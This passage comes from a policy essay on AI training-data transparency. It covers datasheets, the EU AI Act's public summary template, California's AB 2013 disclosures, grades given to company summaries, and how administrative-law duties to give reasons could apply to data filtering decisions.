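Critics object that developers write these documents about their own datasets. Gebru and colleagues concede that a datasheet is not "verification or proof of a dataset's composition", and that it may expose its makers to legal risk, which gives them a reason to be vague. Honest teams also make mistakes. At Google, Pushkarna and colleagues saw teams copy a finished card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the blank template, which spread inaccurate answers from one card to the next. Teams also wrote "N/A" when they were unsure, so readers could not tell whether a question was irrelevant or had gone unanswered.

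Google responded by having people who did not know the dataset review each card. Their first comments were too speculative to be useful, so the company asked them to rate five qualities, including accountability and risk, and to give evidence and a suggested improvement with every rating. *AI Data Development* (2025) scores datasheets, giving one point for a clearly stated purpose, zero for a vague one and minus one if the purpose is missing. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) proposes automated checks that must cite the passage behind each answer. These methods can catch evasive answers, but a clear, false answer could still pass.

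A better reply is that people can contradict a specific answer. Shen and colleagues expect that challenges to false disclosures may have to come from data workers, vendors and consumers who know the truth. If a datasheet says that a labeller's employer paid 15 dollars an hour and she got two, she can dispute it, which she could not do if the answer were left blank. This works only if someone will listen to her, and for many facts about a dataset there may be no such witness. It would also help if outsiders wrote the documents, as with nutrition labels, but they would need access to the data, which owners of proprietary datasets may refuse, as Chmielinski and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that someone could misuse a future label to "ethics-wash" a dataset with known problems.

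Documents also go out of date. Smith and colleagues repeat a common criticism that static disclosures describe a changing system at only one moment. For example, a perfect datasheet for BookCorpus from 2014 would have listed 406 books as free that later had a price. Gebru and colleagues say that every new version of a dataset should come with a new datasheet, and that constantly changing data needs different questions, such as how many items arrive per second instead of how many there are. Nutrition labels carry a date, and Chmielinski and colleagues argue that much of their content stays valid as long as the dataset's structure and uses don't change. These rules are sensible, but they depend on someone continuing to update the documents, and Rondina and colleagues found that none of the 100 datasets they studied had information on how its makers managed older versions.

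The hardest objection to datasheets is scale. A datasheet suits a dataset with identifiable makers and clear boundaries, but a developer may train one model on hundreds of datasets and billions of web pages. For combined datasets, Bender and Friedman propose attaching the statements for all the sources as an appendix. Mahari and colleagues consider separate documents too hard to navigate, even in the rare case where every source has a good one. Their tools instead generate a "data provenance card", a structured file of sources, creators, licences, languages and tasks that works like a bibliography. Anyone can search it, and a developer who merges two datasets can simply join their cards.

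Gebru and colleagues say they do not intend datasheets to be automated, and generating them by software seems to defeat the purpose of making creators think. Researchers are exploring automation anyway. *MetaGAI* (2026), for example, is a benchmark of how well AI systems write model and data cards. Pushkarna and colleagues suggest a reasonable division of labour, in which software reports sizes and statistics, often more accurately than people can, while the makers have to explain their decisions and assumptions themselves.

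That division also suggests what to ask the makers of a web crawl. They can say which pages they wanted, which they dropped and what they hoped to achieve. Bender and Friedman call this explanation the curation rationale, and consider it especially important for datasets too large to inspect by hand. The makers cannot describe every writer or obtain everyone's consent after the fact, and a list of billions of pages would help few readers.

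## The case for standard summaries and statistics

A developer that cannot describe every page it crawled can still state roughly how much data it used, where most of it came from and whether the data included its users' conversations. An aggregate summary collects these answers in a few pages, so even a small developer can produce one. If every developer answers the same questions, readers can compare models. Totals and categories also reveal much less to a competitor than the data would. Because the burden is light, a legislature can require a summary from every developer, including those that would never publish a datasheet by choice.

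Rondina and colleagues found that voluntary documentation tends to skip awkward points such as consent, so it matters that summaries are compulsory. A developer that must tick yes or no has to commit to an answer that others can dispute. The EU and California both require summaries, but only the EU prescribes a common form.

### The EU template

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as one behind a chatbot, to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". Providers must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Open-source developers must also publish the summary, although they are exempt from some of the Act's other duties.

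The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the template and the reasoning behind it. Under recital 107 of the AI Act, a summary should be "generally comprehensive" but not "technically detailed", and should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. The Commission also intended the summary for other readers, including researchers, people whose personal data a developer used, and companies that build on a model and need to judge how diverse its data was.

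| Section | What the developer must state | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General information | Its name; the model's name, EU release date and any model it builds on; the types of data, with a size range and description for each; the latest collection date; the languages | Exact sizes, and the proportions of different sources |
| 2.1 Public datasets | The name of each large dataset, with a link; a general description of the others | The names of smaller datasets |
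| 2.2 Private datasets | For data licensed from rightsholders, only whether it has any and of what type; for other private data, names that are already public and a general description of the rest | Who licensed the data, and what it contains |
| 2.3 Crawled data | The names, purposes and behaviour of its crawlers; the collection period; the kinds of site and content; a list of the top domains | Most domain names, and all individual pages |
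| 2.4 User data | Whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and which services | How much it used |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Whether it trained on the output of AI models, and which models | How much it used, and the prompts |
| 2.6 Other sources | A description of anything else, such as media it digitised or examples that people labelled for it | Quantities, and what the labellers earned |
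| 3.1 Opt-outs | How it respects copyright opt-outs, and whether it signed the EU's code of practice | Which sites it excluded |
| 3.2 Illegal content | A general description of how it avoids or removes such material | The details of its filters |

The size ranges are very wide. For text, a developer chooses between less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, so one dataset in the middle range could be ten thousand times the size of another. The cutoffs are 1 million and 1 billion images, and 10,000 and 1 million hours for audio and video. Maynard, who collects these summaries, compared eleven entries and found six models in the top range for text, five in the middle and none at the bottom. The top range included Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, as well as an open model with only three billion parameters.

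A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data of any one type that the developer used. At most 33 datasets can therefore qualify for each type. This is a sensible way to keep the list short, but a developer does not have to name a small public dataset even if it has a large effect on the model, as Olmo 3's mid-training data had on mathematics.

For crawled data, the developer must list the top 10 percent of all domain names, ranked by how much content it scraped from each. Smaller companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. A start-up that scraped 20 million domains would list 1,000 of them, while a large lab with the same crawl would list 2 million, probably including every major publisher.

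The Commission set these levels of detail partly to protect trade secrets. It requires the most detail about public datasets, because anyone can already download them, and the least about licensed data, reasoning that rightsholders already know about contracts they are party to. That reasoning is weaker where an agency or collecting society signed for them. A freelance writer may not know that her publisher licensed its archive, and she could not find out from a ticked box for "text".

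The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to order corrections and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The office is therefore a forum in Bovens's sense, because it can impose consequences. It may check whether a provider filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular works are in the data.

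### California's twelve items

AB 2013 required developers of generative AI to post documentation of their training data on their websites by 1 January 2026, and requires them to do so again before each new release or substantial modification. It covers systems released since 1 January 2022. It exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. The enacted text lists twelve items for the documentation (AGORA, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, 2024). The legislature kept all twelve when it re-enacted the section in 2025 (AGORA, *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, 2025).

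The original bill was shorter but would have produced far more information. The version that Assembly Member Irwin introduced in January 2024 (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2024) required "a description of each dataset", covering its source or owner, its categories of data, when the data was collected, when the developer first and last used it, and whether it was bought, licensed or in the public domain. Opponents objected that this was technically unworkable, that key terms were vague and that trade secrets would lose protection. As Shen and colleagues recount, committee amendments then replaced "a description" with "a high-level summary". Later changes let developers give numbers in general ranges and narrowed the bill from AI to generative AI.

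Legislators also added questions, including two on personal and consumer information, but the enacted law lets a developer answer once for all its datasets together. A developer with 100 datasets would have had to give about 500 answers under the original bill, and must give twelve under the enacted law. The answers can also be less informative. The bill would have required the legal status of each dataset. The law requires a developer to state only whether its datasets include any protected material, and almost any developer that trains on the web can truthfully answer yes.

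The table lists the twelve items alongside the answers in OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which is five short paragraphs long.

| Item | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners | Public data, data from third parties, data from users and human trainers, synthetic data |
| 2. How the data serves the system's purpose | It helps the systems "better understand human language and the world" |
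| 3. Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" |
| 4. Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| 5. Copyright, trademarks and patents | Some data "may be protected by copyright", and some is in the public domain |
| 6. Whether bought or licensed | No direct answer, only a mention of partnerships with third parties |
| 7. Personal information | Some data may include it |
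| 8. Aggregate consumer information (about groups, not individuals) | Some data may include it |
| 9. Cleaning and processing | "A variety of techniques", and steps to reduce personal information |
| 10. Collection period | From about 2018, and continuing |
| 11. Date of first use | 2021 |
| 12. Synthetic data | Yes |

Anthropic's statement is longer than OpenAI's and goes through the items one by one. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two statements, notes that Anthropic discloses using a general-purpose web crawler and tools to obscure sensitive data, but that neither company names a single dataset. Google's statement is about as brief as OpenAI's and covers all its generative services, from Ads to YouTube. According to Shen and colleagues, Google states that some of its datasets include personal or consumer information, while the other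 two companies write that theirs "may".

Anthropic's training data disclosure is long but imprecise. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, notes that it gives the size of the data as "billions of tokens", although Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion by 2024. For the collection period, Anthropic refers readers to each model's own documentation, but Johnston could not find the period or any date of first use in the document for Claude Opus 4.7. He suspects that Claude wrote the disclosure, partly because an AI detector classed all of it as machine-written. He also asked Claude to write a deliberately vague policy for an imaginary lab, and some of its phrases nearly matched Anthropic's. If a chatbot with no knowledge of the company's data can produce much the same statement, an overseer learns little from it. Johnston still thinks Anthropic's disclosure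 may be the best of its kind.

All three companies may still be complying with the law. Goodwin notes that the statute does not define a "high-level summary", and no official guidance does either. It also names no enforcer and sets no penalty. Shen and colleagues expect the state's attorney general to enforce it under California's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to 2,500 dollars per violation. Private parties could sue only if the missing disclosure had cost them money, and could not collect penalties. A candid disclosure might provoke a much more expensive copyright suit.

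### How the EU summaries score

The EU's standard template lets evaluators grade developers against one another. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) breaks the template into 242 small checks, such as one for the provider's name and another for its contact details. An evaluator scores each check 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiplies the score by a weight for importance, and a second person verifies the result.

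Each check falls under one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score, which reflects how well a developer provides the information. Accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score, which reflects whether people can find, understand and act on it. The researchers average the checks for each quality within each of eight parts of the summary, then average across qualities and parts, and convert the two scores into letter grades.

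These grades do not establish whether a summary complies with the law. The researchers count optional fields as compulsory to reward developers who volunteer more, so a summary that met only the legal minimum would lose marks. They also skip questions that do not apply. Bria AI trains its image models only on licensed data, and the template requires little about such data, so the company earned a high grade without having to disclose much. The graders also cannot see a closed lab's data, so a high score for correctness cannot guarantee that the contents are true.

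The researchers, two of whom work at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, have repeated their search as the rules took effect. The August figures come from the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and the December figures come from its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*.

| Date in 2026 | Summaries found | Models that lacked one |
|---|---|---|
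| 20 January | 4, plus a similar document from Microsoft | No count |
| 7 August | 39 | 20 |
| 2 December | 80 | 46 |

In January, the researchers found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. All six had published at least one by December, four months after fines became possible. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary, but Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek have since published summaries too.

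The total of 80 makes the industry look somewhat better than it should, because 20 of those summaries are Microsoft's, several of them for old models in its Phi series. Google accounts for 14 of the 46 models without a summary, Anthropic for 6 and OpenAI for 4. Some of these gaps are disputable, since one summary may lawfully cover several models if its content would be identical, and the lab calls its list preliminary. The list may also be too short, since it includes nothing from Alibaba or Moonshot, two Chinese developers with prominent recent models.

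The December grades separate small open developers from the largest laboratories quite clearly.

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | Luciole Base | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| SpeakLeash | Bielik v3 11B Instruct | B+ | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
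| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

No summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta has scored above C for usefulness. Company size does not fully explain the grades, because NVIDIA's summary for its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models earned a B and a C+, while the much smaller Midjourney got a D and a D+. In August the graders found that most developers who used Common Crawl did not state which snapshots they had used, that Mistral had not named its crawler, and that Microsoft had written that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content. Microsoft's wording is easy to understand but gives a reader nothing to act on. In January the graders had found that Microsoft, in its document for Phi-4, answered a question about public data by saying that it follows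 all laws on personal information.

Blankvoort and colleagues argue in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that if small teams can complete the template without much trouble, wealthy labs can too. This is largely right, though the small teams had an easier job. The Apertus and SmolLM3 teams ran no crawlers and used no customer data, so whole sections of the template did not apply to them, and they had already published the names of their datasets. A large lab has more sources to describe and a greater risk of being sued. But the template requires little about licensed data, which accounts for much of the extra complexity, and a company can presumably name its own crawler.

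The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores companies on a wider range of disclosures. Shen and colleagues say ten of its indicators concern data, including its size, its composition and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. In the 2025 index, CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* credits the company with disclosing how it acquires data. In the supporting passage, from the document that accompanied Claude 4, Anthropic lists public web pages, third-party data, contractors' work, data from users who opted in and data it generated itself, and says its crawler follows robots.txt. A company can therefore earn credit for disclosing the kinds of methods it uses without naming a site or supplier. Shen and colleagues accept that such an index allows comparisons between developers, but find it unclear what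 protection each indicator is meant to produce.

### A photographer looks for her website

Suppose a photographer with a small portfolio site wants to know whether OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on her pictures. She first has to find OpenAI's training data summary, which the company links to from a general help page about the AI Act, not from the documents that describe the model. She can expect to understand more of the summary than she can act on, since the AI Accountability Lab gave it 67.6 percent for transparency and 47.5 percent for usefulness.

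The size range for images will not help her because a few hundred photographs would not change it. OpenAI mentions datasets of images with text in the part on public data, and describes its datasets as "global in scope, multilingual". That description fits too many collections to help her. A name and version might have let her search a dataset's list of web addresses for her domain.

OpenAI also says it takes steps to apply opt-outs to public web datasets, including any available robots.txt instructions to its crawler, GPTBot. This is mildly reassuring if she blocked GPTBot long ago, but she cannot tell whether OpenAI applied the block or whether someone had already copied her pictures into a dataset. She also cannot tell whether OpenAI's practice has changed, because its summaries for the older GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6 Astra contain the same passage.

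The list of top domains is the field most likely to answer her question, but the lab's August review found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Even a complete list would leave out nine domains in ten, probably including a site as small as hers, so its absence would not prove that the provider hadn't crawled it. She could check her server's records for visits from GPTBot. But a visit would not prove that OpenAI used the pictures for training, and pictures that reached the company through another organisation's dataset would leave no such record.

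She can still write to OpenAI. The Commission recommends that developers act in good faith and tell rightsholders who ask about an unlisted domain whether they scraped it and used it for training. This is voluntary, so OpenAI may decline, and the AI Office does not investigate individual works. Her remaining options are mediation or a lawsuit, which she would have to start without knowing whether she had a case. She needs membership access, which neither the EU nor California requires. She would learn more from Apertus, since its list of datasets is public.

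### Is the template at fault, or the answers?

*A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), which Zuzanna Warso wrote for the European think tank Open Future, predicted several of these problems a few days after the template came out. Warso welcomed the template's coverage of every training stage and its broad view of who has an interest in the data, both of which resemble proposals Open Future had made with the Mozilla Foundation. But she objected that the Commission had diluted the details. Open Future had wanted precise sizes, more information about licensed data, and technical descriptions of filtering and annotation that would let researchers study bias. Warso warned that companies could answer a request for a "general description" with boilerplate about state-of-the-art filters.

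She also objects to the wording of the domain rule. Open Future had proposed a separate list for each type of data, containing the top 5 percent of domains or 100,000 of them, with weights. The Commission asks for a single list of the top 10 percent, "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable", and does not specify how to compare a page of text with a photograph. For a crawl of 900 text sites and 100 photo sites, separate top 10 percent lists would name 90 text sites and 10 photo sites. A combined ranking by number of files might name 100 text sites and no photo sites, while a ranking by storage space might name all 100 photo sites and no text sites, because pictures take up far more room. The word "representative" should rule out such extremes, but a developer could argue over what it means.

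In its notice, the European Commission argues that the Act requires only a summary and that details of individual works would go beyond that. It asked for specifics only where people need them to exercise their rights, and tried to keep commercially sensitive information about sources and curation confidential. In its published answers to common questions, it adds that the template limits the administrative burden to what the summary's purpose requires. This is a fair defence of the size ranges, since a photographer gains nothing from an exact token count. It is less convincing for researchers and for companies that build on a model, because the Commission also recognises their interests and they would learn a good deal from the proportions of different sources.

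The Commission decided that rightsholders needed the domain list, but developers have left it out. The problem is more with developers' answers than with the template, and the AI Office, which is already investigating compliance, can demand corrections.

Developers have said little publicly in their defence. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) reported that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models with only a short passage each about training data, although all three had signed the EU's code of practice. When the news site Euractiv asked about this in January, Google and OpenAI replied that they were still working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not respond, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. OpenAI has also promised, in a general statement on European policy, to keep strengthening its compliance, and has called for "a pragmatic, proportionate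 and risk-based approach". xAI has objected most forcefully. It is suing to block California's law and argues that such disclosures would benefit competitors more than consumers.

Warso and her colleague Paul Keller suspect that all the major developers train on nearly the same public web data, so complete lists of their top domains would look almost identical and expose no secrets. No lab has published a list that would test this, and Orr points out that outsiders do not know how the labs' crawlers choose pages, which is a reason not to assume it. If Warso and Keller are right, the lists would do little to explain why one model behaves differently from another, but a publisher could still use them to learn who had copied its site.

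Some improvements would take developers almost no extra work. *Recommendations* (Blankvoort et al., 2026) asks the AI Office to replace some free-text answers with structured fields, explain what a good answer contains, and test the form with its intended users. It also proposes a central website for all the summaries. The photographer could then find OpenAI's summary in a minute, though she would still need the list of domains.

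## The case for reasoned explanations, drawn from administrative law

A publisher could learn from a complete list of domains that a developer had crawled its site, but not why the developer's filters kept that site and dropped a similar one, or whether anyone checked what the filters had removed. US government agencies have to answer such questions about many of their decisions. A court can set a decision aside because the agency's reasons are missing, unsupported or false, even if the agency had the power to make it. Developers have no such duty, but the rules courts have worked out for agencies give a fairly precise idea of what a good explanation of a data decision would contain.

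### What an institution does, and why

Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, distinguish two kinds of transparency. Fishbowl transparency lets the public see what an institution holds and does, for example through open meetings or requests for documents. Reasoned transparency requires the institution to explain why it acted, by applying its principles to the evidence it collected and showing why it rejected the alternatives. This explanation is meant to help readers judge whether the reasoning is sound, whereas a historian's account of the same decision might focus on who lobbied whom.

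Publishing a dataset and filling in most of the EU template are both forms of fishbowl transparency. According to Coglianese and Lehr, US law demands neither fishbowl nor reasoned transparency in full. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government documents, has nine main exemptions, including one for trade secrets. An agency doesn't have to explain why it inspects one factory and not another. When it does have to give reasons, they seldom need to be exhaustive, and a court will uphold a decision "of less than ideal clarity" if it can reasonably follow the agency's reasoning.

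The two kinds still depend on each other, because an institution cannot justify a decision without saying what it decided and on what facts. Two disputes over secret algorithms suggest how much it has to reveal. In Wisconsin, a defendant objected that the judge who sentenced him had used a risk score whose formula was a trade secret. The state's supreme court rejected the objection because the company had released its list of variables and he could check that the answers about him were correct. In Houston, a school district used a vendor's secret software to rate teachers and dismiss those with poor ratings, and the teachers could not verify their scores. A federal court let their claim go forward without asking the vendor to reveal its secrets. If the secret ratings proved unfair, the district would have to evaluate its teachers another way.

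Coglianese and Lehr write about machine learning in government, where officials often cannot explain a system's predictions in plain words. They conclude that an agency can usually satisfy the courts by showing that the system has a lawful goal, that tests confirm it works, and that officials use it as intended. The same approach suits a data filter. A developer may be unable to explain why its classifier gave one web page a score of 0.81, but the developer can still say what the classifier was meant to remove, how often it was wrong, and why it was preferred to a list of banned words.

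### How courts test an agency's reasons

A court must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency relied on when it made the order. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). In 1937 a utility holding company filed a plan to reorganise under the supervision of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and its managers bought preferred shares in the company while this and later plans were pending. The SEC found no fraud, but it refused to let the managers convert those shares into stock in the new company, as other shareholders could. It said that courts had long forbidden such trading by people in positions of trust, but the Supreme Court found that they had not. The SEC also offered the Court a better argument, drawn from its experience of how much power managers have during a reorganisation. The Court refused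 to uphold the order on that basis because the SEC had not relied on that argument when it made the order.

The dispute returned to the U.S. Supreme Court four years later. The SEC had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", this time relying on its experience and on the statute, and the Court upheld the order. The managers had won only a better explanation. The Court also stressed that an agency must state its grounds clearly enough that a court does not have to guess at them.

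This rule is stricter than the one for other public bodies. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* notes that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and that appeals courts can affirm a judgment even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons. Courts used to be as lenient with agencies. *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (Pierce, 2026) describes a 1935 case where the Supreme Court upheld an agency's action because its lawyer could suggest a plausible justification. Almost any decision about training data would pass that older test, since a competent lawyer can think of a plausible reason for almost any filter.

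*State Farm* (1983) deals with what the reasons must contain. The federal road safety agency had withdrawn a requirement that carmakers fit automatic seatbelts or airbags, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that the agency had not given an adequate basis and explanation for doing so. As Pierce recounts, the agency had failed to consider an alternative to scrapping the rule, and had relied on a finding that its own evidence contradicted. The judgment lists four faults that normally make an agency's rule unlawful: relying on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignoring an important aspect of the problem, giving an explanation that runs counter to the evidence, or giving one too implausible to put down to expertise. An agency that changes course must also admit the change and explain it. Four of the nine justices would have accepted a newly elected government's different priorities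 as a good reason for reappraising a rule.

An agency also has to show the data behind its reasons. In December 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency limited dust emissions from new cement plants to 0.30 pounds per ton of material fed into the kiln, saying existing equipment could achieve this. Three months later it published a fuller justification, based mainly on its own tests of working plants. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (Leventhal, 1973), the court sent the standard back to the agency. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Ruckelshaus*, the agency had not given manufacturers its test results and methods early enough for them to comment, and had not properly answered their technical criticisms.

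The same court applied this rule in 2008 to the Federal Communications Commission, which had released staff studies with parts blacked out. The court required it to disclose those parts. A developer does something similar if it reports how many bad pages a filter removed but not how many good ones it removed.

An agency can satisfy all these rules with a well-argued but untrue reason. In 2018 the US commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, decided to ask everyone in the 2020 census whether they were citizens, against the unanimous advice of the Census Bureau's experts. He said the Justice Department had requested the question to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The trial court authorised lawyers to question senior officials under oath, according to the Federalist Society's summary of the case. The judge found that Ross had been looking into the question long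 before the Justice Department asked for it, Courthouse News Service reports.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to send back the commerce secretary's decision to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, because the evidence did not match his explanation. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2019) describes the rationale as "reasonable and reasonably explained" but contrived. The majority wrote that "accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise" (quoted in Northwest Public Broadcasting's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census*). The census went ahead without the question.

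Courts don't often go this far. Coglianese and Lehr, writing a few months before that judgment, noted that judges ordinarily don't examine officials' private motives and defer to agencies most on technical matters. By one count they cite, the Supreme Court had reviewed 64 agency actions under this standard since 1982 and upheld more than 90 percent of them. In a 2011 case, Alaska complained that a federal agency hadn't explained why it chose one of 31 possible models of the beluga whale population. The court accepted the choice, largely because independent scientists had reviewed the model and nobody had proposed a better method. A developer with a technical team and a tidy report would probably do well under this kind of review.

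Courts may also narrow the doctrine. Pierce quotes Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, who wrote as an appeals court judge in the 2008 case that the rule about disclosing data "stands on a shaky legal foundation" because the statute on agency procedure does not mention it. Pierce thinks the Court could make a good textual case for overruling *State Farm*, though the Court relied on the duty to explain a change of position as recently as 2025. A legislature could still write these rules explicitly into an AI law, so that nobody would have to infer them from a 1946 statute.

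### A record for one filtering decision

Suppose a developer wants to keep sexually explicit web pages out of its pre-training data. In a public summary, it might say only that it filters unsuitable content. A record that met the courts' tests could fit on one page, as in the example below. The developer and all the figures are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Remove every English page that the classifier scores at 0.8 or above for sexual content, on a scale from 0 to 1. This removes 60 million of 2 billion pages. The head of pre-training data took the decision on 3 March, seven weeks before training began. |
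| Aim | Stop the model giving explicit answers to people who did not ask for them. The target is at most 15 such answers per 10,000 ordinary prompts. |
| Evidence | The team trained two small models on the same data, except that one lacked the removed pages. The unfiltered model gave 41 explicit answers per 10,000 prompts and the filtered model gave 9. |
| Alternatives rejected | No filter, with correction in post-training: 22 explicit answers, above the target. A list of banned words: 11, but 31 percent of the pages it removed were harmless. A cut-off of 0.95, which removes 40 million pages: 24, above the target. |
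| Measured side effects | Staff read 10,000 removed pages chosen at random. They judged 8,800 to be explicit, 700 to be about sexual health and 500 to be harmless in other ways, which implies a loss of about 4.2 million health pages. On a test of sexual-health knowledge, the unfiltered model scored 71 percent, the filtered model 64, and a model with the 0.95 cut-off 70. Pages about gay and lesbian life made up 1 percent of all pages but 9 percent of the harmless ones removed. |
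| Disagreement | One reviewer preferred the 0.95 cut-off because of the health scores. |
| Conditions for review | Before the next training run, or sooner if the finished model scores below 60 percent on the health test or an outside group shows that staff misjudged its pages. Someone who did not take the original decision will carry out the review. |
| Supporting material | The classifier, the 10,000 pages with the staff's judgments, the small models' answers, and earlier drafts of this record, all kept for inspectors. |

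A sexual-health charity could use this page to point out that the 0.95 cut-off would have saved nearly all of the lost health knowledge but produced 15 more explicit answers per 10,000 prompts. It could also ask who set the target at 15, since two of the alternatives failed only because of that number. The developer might have a good answer, perhaps that schools use its model, but it would have to give that answer, and the charity could compare it with what the developer wrote in March.

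Even releasing the full dataset would not have helped the charity, because the deleted pages would not be in it. Someone could crawl the web again and look for what was missing, but could not easily tell whether this filter had removed a page or the crawler had never found it. An explanation is most valuable for exclusions like these.

The date in the first row addresses the problem in *Chenery*, the rejected alternatives address the one in *State Farm*, and the side effects address the one in *Portland Cement*. An inspector could check the supporting material for a contrived reason, as the trial judge did in the census case. The published page names no website and gives a competitor little help in rebuilding the classifier. An inspector could examine the rest confidentially.

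A training pipeline contains hundreds of choices, so explaining them all could take a lot of work. Federal agencies face the same problem, and Coglianese and Lehr note that the law requires a written assessment of costs and benefits only for the most significant rules. A developer could likewise keep full records only for filters that remove more than a set share of the data or that heavily affect one group of people. Much of the evidence may already exist, because developers test their data choices on small models for their own purposes, as the Olmo team did when choosing its mix of topics.

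Large laboratories tend to publish reasons about model behaviour rather than training data. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, explains why the company generally prefers cultivating good judgment in the model to giving it fixed rules. It also explains that Claude should put human oversight first for now because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. It warns that training a model on a narrow rule, such as always recommending professional help even when this doesn't serve the person, might lead the model to see itself as caring more about covering itself than about helping.

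This reasoning includes an aim and a rejected alternative, and a reader can disagree with it. But it is a less detailed record of a decision than the invented page above. The constitution gives no measurements to support its prediction about narrow rules, and Anthropic expects to revise the document but does not specify what result would change its mind. The constitution also does not explain which documents the company kept or dropped in pre-training. The Olmo paper comes closer to the invented page in the evidence it provides, though it also leaves some filters unexplained.

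### Better decisions, or only better received ones

Having to justify a decision might improve it, even if no outsider uses the explanation. Psychologists have tested this many times, usually by telling some participants that they will have to defend their judgments. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that the benefit depends heavily on the conditions. People think harder and more self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is more interested in how people decided than in the outcome.

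The timing of a demand for reasons matters a great deal. In one of Tetlock's experiments, participants read evidence from a murder case, and most gave too much weight to whatever they had read first. Those who knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict avoided this mistake, but those who learned it only after reading the evidence did not. In another experiment, people who had already committed to an opinion and expected to be questioned about it collected arguments in its favour. People who knew their audience's opinions tended to shift their own towards them.

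These results support the rule in *Chenery* for a reason the justices did not give. A team that has to write its record before training begins may still change the filter, while a team that writes it after a press inquiry will mostly defend what it did. The results also suggest that developers should not be able to predict who will review the record, because if they knew that only a copyright lawyer would read it, they would write it for copyright lawyers.

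Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability helps with mistakes that come from too little thought but can worsen others. For example, accountable people sometimes give more weight to irrelevant details, perhaps because they want to show that they have considered everything. Most of the evidence comes from individuals making brief judgments in laboratories. A company's data team has months, a budget and a legal department, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

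Other experiments have tested whether explanations make people accept decisions. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues gave participants short descriptions of how representatives in a school had reached a decision. Openness increased acceptance, but it did not have to be the fishbowl kind. Representatives who met behind closed doors and carefully justified their decision afterwards won about as much acceptance as those who met in the open. Open meetings did better only when the discussion came close to an ideal of fair and reasoned debate. In a separate experiment, de Fine Licht found that openness was less welcome when a decision traded human life or health against other goods.

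For oversight, this finding is closer to a warning, because it suggests that a developer could keep its data and meetings closed and still win people over with a well-written rationale. People's acceptance of a decision does not show that it was open to effective scrutiny, which requires that someone could find out if it was wrong. The participants could not check whether the reasons they read were the real ones. Ross's explanation for the census question was also reasonable and well presented, and many people might have accepted it if the challengers had not obtained the evidence behind it.

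A change to an explanation can even increase trust while making the explanation less useful for oversight. If the invented developer deleted the row on side effects, its page would probably reassure more readers but would be useless to the charity. A survey showing that customers trust a company's explanations is therefore weak evidence that those explanations support oversight. More informative measures would be how often an outsider's question led the company to correct a filter, or how often inspectors found that the evidence did not match the stated reasons.

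### Companies are not agencies

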